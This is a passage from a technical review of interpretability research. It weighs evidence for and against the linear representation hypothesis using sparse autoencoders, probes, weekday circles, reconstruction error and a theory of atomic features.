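Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse this problem for very sparse features. They approximate the loss by considering inputs with one active feature at a time. The approximate loss is zero whenever the autoencoder reproduces each of those inputs, and many dictionaries can do that. In a synthetic test with four features, an autoencoder had almost no loss even though its directions were rotated away from all the true ones. They propose fixing some of the learned directions to features that must be known in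 advance.

In the two-feature example, a linear probe on all the latents can still read both features, because the exact reconstruction $Dz$ is a weighted sum of the latents. The wrong dictionary matters more under superposition, when a linear rule on $x$ can't read a feature and the nonlinear step needed to read it has to happen in computing the latents. Better inference can provide that step only if the dictionary has a suitable column.

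Changing the exponent of the loss wouldn't rule out this dictionary either, because zero error raised to the fourth power is still zero. The exponent can affect the choice between two dictionaries only if at least one leaves some reconstruction error. An L1 penalty favours the true dictionary here. When only feature 1 is active, at amplitude 1, the latents sum to 1 with the true dictionary and 1.41 with the wrong one.

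## What follows for the linear representation hypothesis

When a linear probe or an autoencoder fails to find a feature, it is tempting to count the failure against the linear representation hypothesis. That conclusion needs three premises besides the failure itself:

1. If a network represents a feature linearly, some linear rule can read it from the activations.
2. If such a rule exists, the probe or autoencoder will find it.
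3. The property under test is one that the network represents as a single feature.

Activations can be exact weighted sums of feature directions even when no linear rule can recover the features from them, because interference grows with the number of active features. In the synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, every activation was a weighted sum by construction, yet linear probes performed much worse than a sparse-coding method that was given the feature matrix.

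Researchers can also miss a linear rule that exists. The autoencoder's dictionary may have no column for the feature, or a poorly fitted probe may perform worse than the best linear rule. Researchers may also test for the wrong property, as when they trained probes on the Othello network to detect black stones instead of the stones of the player to move.

Even when a feature really has no working linear rule, that may be weak evidence about what networks can represent. Some features in the small networks trained with squared error had no such rule, but networks of the same size trained with fourth-power error had one for every feature when few features were active.

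### All features or some

Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some of them are. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak one, because it doesn't claim that any particular feature is linear.

As a counterexample to the strong version, Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that represent a token's position in concentric layers, so the length of the activation carries information as well as its direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but that linear directions can approximate some interpretable features.

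A more informative question is which features are linear. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues on two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A linear map could turn the activation for a country into one for its capital, but no such map worked for companies and their CEOs. Linear maps tended to appear for relations whose two terms often occur together in the training text. This correlation doesn't establish that co-occurrence causes the linear structure.

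### Why later layers might need linear features

The best general argument for the hypothesis is that a network has to use its own features. Garg and colleagues quote this argument from Elhage and colleagues. A typical layer computes weighted sums and then applies a nonlinearity, so a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in one step if it is represented linearly, but not if it is represented nonlinearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adds that normalisation layers rescale activations, which may favour storing information in an activation's direction instead of its length.

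The argument shows that linear features are convenient, but not that every feature the network uses must be linearly accessible. One reason is that, as Garg and colleagues point out, a layer with $d_2$ neurons contains only $d_2$ linear probes. If an activation holds 65,536 features and the next layer has 16,384 neurons, at least three quarters of the features have no neuron of their own. The layer must therefore be doing something other than extracting features one at a time, and it doesn't need to read all of them.

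The network can also take more than one step. Consider again three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, with at most two active. No linear rule can tell whether $b_1$ is above 0.5, because the boundary is a V. But two neurons can each handle one arm of it:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.577x_2 - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.577x_2 - 0.5).$$

The first neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(b_1 - b_3 - 0.5)$ and the second computes $\text{ReLU}(b_1 - b_2 - 0.5)$. If $b_1$ is above 0.5, feature 1 is active, so at least one of $b_2$ and $b_3$ is zero and the sum of the neurons' outputs is positive. If $b_1$ is 0.5 or less, both neurons output zero. The network can therefore use a property that no linear probe can read from $x$, but it needs one extra layer to do so.

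The argument from later layers should be strongest at the final layer, where the model's logits are linear readouts of the activation. Lee and colleagues note that the theoretical results deriving linear features from the training objective apply only to that layer. Yet probing and steering usually work best in the middle of the network, such as at layer 15 of a 28-layer model, and nobody has fully explained why.

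Lee and colleagues also distinguish how a representation forms from how the model uses it. A successful probe shows that a feature is linearly readable, but only an intervention can show that later layers rely on it. The argument from later layers is about use, so most probing results don't test it.

### Circles in activation space

Some features may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into either statistically independent parts or a mixture, where some inputs lie in a lower-dimensional set and the rest lie elsewhere. A feature combining latitude and longitude can be split in the first way, and one with a separate direction for each breed of dog can be split in the second.

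Researchers searched for irreducible multidimensional features by grouping the columns of an autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three of 1,000 groups formed circles, with weekdays, months and years in the correct order. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on their combined score for irreducibility.

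The circles also affect behaviour. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is". When the researchers changed the position on the weekday circle to another day's and averaged out the rest of the activation, the effect in early layers was almost as large as when they replaced the whole activation.

This result counts against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against linear accessibility. The circle lies in a plane, so two linear readouts give the coordinates of any point on it. A linear readout with a threshold can also detect each day. If the seven days are equally spaced on a unit circle, projecting onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday and at most about 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the rest.

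Engels and colleagues also found that "very early" moves a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moves it towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states. Clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases like "very rainy" moved activations about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas steering equally far along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

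In web text, the context before a weekday mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. Weekdays are discrete, so continuous properties such as colour or temperature could behave differently.

Whether the states are discrete matters for the counterexample. Under the strict definition, seven exact points in a plane would be reducible, because a line through any two of them contains exactly two sevenths of the inputs. Engels and colleagues used graded scores in practice, so the circle still scored highly. But the weekdays may be better thought of as seven one-dimensional features with related directions.

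A model can also arrange features in a circle without computing with angles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle but answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with successful interventions on circles if the model uses the circle to identify the month in the question and a separate mechanism to do the sum.

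*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the weighted-sum model to curved features. Here an activation is a sum of points on several low-dimensional surfaces, and an ordinary feature is the special case where the surface is a ray. An autoencoder can represent a surface with a few columns that span it, or with many columns that each cover a small region. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained autoencoders mix the two strategies inefficiently. As a result, one curved feature can activate several latents, so L0 can overstate the number of active features.

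### Encoders that assume a geometry

An autoencoder can also miss a feature because of the shape of the regions where its latents are active. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out these shapes for common encoders. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the concept is linearly separable from the others. TopK can separate some concepts that a flat boundary can't, if they differ in angle, but its fixed number of active latents doesn't suit concepts that differ in dimension.

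Suppose a network represents "small", "medium" and "large" as $(1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. No ReLU latent can be active for "medium" alone, because "medium" lies between the other two. But size can still be read perfectly as an amplitude, so the lack of a "medium" latent isn't evidence against linear representation. Hindupur and colleagues tested different types of autoencoders on concepts that weren't linearly separable or that differed in dimension, and found that each type missed concepts that violated its assumptions. They conclude that no single type will suit every model.

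Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead use matching pursuit. Each step is a linear projection of what the earlier steps left unexplained, but that remainder is a nonlinear function of the activation, so the method can detect features that no single linear rule can. They found features shared between images and text in a vision-language model, and argue that useful features need not be linearly accessible.

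That would be evidence only against linear accessibility, since matching pursuit still reconstructs activations as weighted sums. The extra features would also have to be real, but when matching pursuit was run on synthetic activations, it tended to fit interference instead.

### The error that a linear map cannot predict

If activations were sparse sums of linear features, a large enough autoencoder should in principle reconstruct them almost perfectly. In practice some error remains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split it into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder $r$:

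$$x - \hat x = Bx + r.$$

They fitted the map $B$ for autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the unexplained share of the activations' variance followed

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 whatever the width. By these fits, going from 16,384 latents to about a million reduces the total from 31% to 22%, while the nonlinear part grows from two fifths of the error to more than half.

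It would be natural to read the nonlinear part as nonlinear features in the model, but the definition doesn't support that. Rearranging the equation gives

$$\hat x = (I-B)x - r,$$

so $r$ is, apart from its sign, the part of the *reconstruction* that a linear map can't predict from the activation. It depends on what the autoencoder does as well as on the model's features.

Linear features alone can produce nonlinear error. Suppose two rare features share one dimension, so that $x = b_1 - b_2$. An autoencoder that has learned only the first feature outputs $\hat x = \text{ReLU}(x)$, and its error is $-b_2$ unless both features are active. A linear function of $x$ explains only half of the error's variance, so the other half is nonlinear. Adding a latent for the second feature removes all of the error.

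Engels, Smith and Tegmark saw something similar in a simulation with 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Their simulated reconstruction left out some of the features but was otherwise exact, and part of the error was still not linearly predictable.

Missing features probably aren't the main cause of the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error in Gemma's middle layers, because that part doesn't shrink as dictionaries grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark attribute most of it to mistakes the autoencoder introduces. A better inference method on the same dictionary lowered the nonlinear part only from 0.122 to 0.117, which suggests that the dictionary or the limit on active latents contributes more than the encoder does.

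They also report a result in the hypothesis's favour. A linear function of the activation predicts its squared length almost perfectly. Sparse linear features can explain this. If the directions are perpendicular with length one and feature $i$ has amplitude $s_i$ whenever it is active, then $b_i^2 = s_ib_i$ and

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i b_i^2 = \sum_i s_ib_i = \Big(\sum_i s_i\varphi_i\Big)^{\!\top} x.$$

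But this is weak support, because activations that vary only a little around a long average vector would pass the same test whatever their features were.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive predictions about autoencoders from the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that every activation is $x = \Phi b$, with at most $k$ features active and no negative amplitudes. They also assume the lower bound in the restricted isometry property, which ensures that two different sparse codes never produce the same activation. The function that recovers the code may be nonlinear, so the theory assumes linear representation but not linear accessibility.

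Their first theorem concerns a rival dictionary that satisfies the same conditions and also describes every activation exactly, with $F'$ columns and at most $k'$ active. It must be the original dictionary, with its columns possibly in a different order, if any of these holds:

- $F' = F$ and $k' = k$
- $k' < k$
- $F' < F$ and $k' < 2k$

So a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use $k$ or more features at a time, which matters because nobody knows how many latents an autoencoder should have.

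The theorem also requires every set of $k$ features to occur together in the inputs, with amplitudes too varied to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Features that exclude each other violate this condition, as do nested features like "dog" and "animal". Features that are strictly on or off also violate it when $k$ is at least 2, because each set then has only one possible code. The theorem therefore does not cover the features assumed in earlier proofs about affine detection.

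A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. If a dictionary with $m$ columns and the right limit on active features comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible squared error, it approximately recovers every feature with

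$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$, under further conditions on the data. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of latents. For 131,072 latents, that is about 360 features, ignoring the constant factor. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features.

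They tested three predictions on two models that turn a text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger autoencoders keep the features of smaller ones | About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent autoencoder had a match in every larger one |
| Autoencoders trained on different texts share features | 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
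| Large autoencoders recover both general and specific features | Recovery of letter prefixes, places and species was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The third prediction goes against the common view that general features split into narrower ones as autoencoders grow. A latent for words beginning with "a" got worse at intermediate sizes and then recovered. But the dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active latents as the largest. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that setting L0 too low mixes features.

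Matching directions are encouraging, but they don't prove that features are atomic, because the training objective can also make directions reproducible. For example, a small L1 penalty made Delisle and Tan's most important latents far more consistent between runs. About 30% of the directions had no lasting match, and the tests haven't covered the internal layers of a language model that generates text.

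Peng and colleagues argue that directions with correlated amplitudes are enough to produce the curves cited as evidence for curved features. In their autoencoders, small groups of latents reproduced the curved arrangement of dates and colours. The separate weekday clusters in Llama fit this account. But any curve in a plane can be described as a sum of two directions with correlated amplitudes, so good reconstruction can't show which description is better. Interventions could help by testing whether the model ever uses one direction without the others.

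### Which version each result tests

The results bear on different claims, so a result against one version may leave another untouched:

| Result | Which features | Claim it bears on | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions must grow roughly with $k^2$ | all at once | linear accessibility | worst |
| Random sets need dimensions proportional to $k\log F$ | all at once | linear accessibility | typical |
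| Separability limit $\kappa$ | one at a time | affine detection | worst |
| Probes for labelled properties | some | linear accessibility | typical |
| Concentric layers in recurrent networks | some | representation as directions | typical |
| Weekday and month circles | some | one direction per feature | typical |
| Nonlinear autoencoder error | all together | mainly the autoencoder's accuracy | typical |
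| Uniqueness of the atomic dictionary | all | linear representation, if its assumptions hold | every input |
| Tests of the atomic theory | mostly common ones | linear representation | typical |

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should state the model, layer, feature, set of inputs and allowed error. Even for a claim this specific, a failed probe does not prove that no affine rule works. A linear programme like the one for the separability limit can prove this from recorded activations, but it needs more than $d+1$ of them, because an affine rule can almost always separate $d+1$ or fewer. Such a proof would refute linear accessibility for that feature on those inputs, but the activations could still be weighted sums of feature directions.
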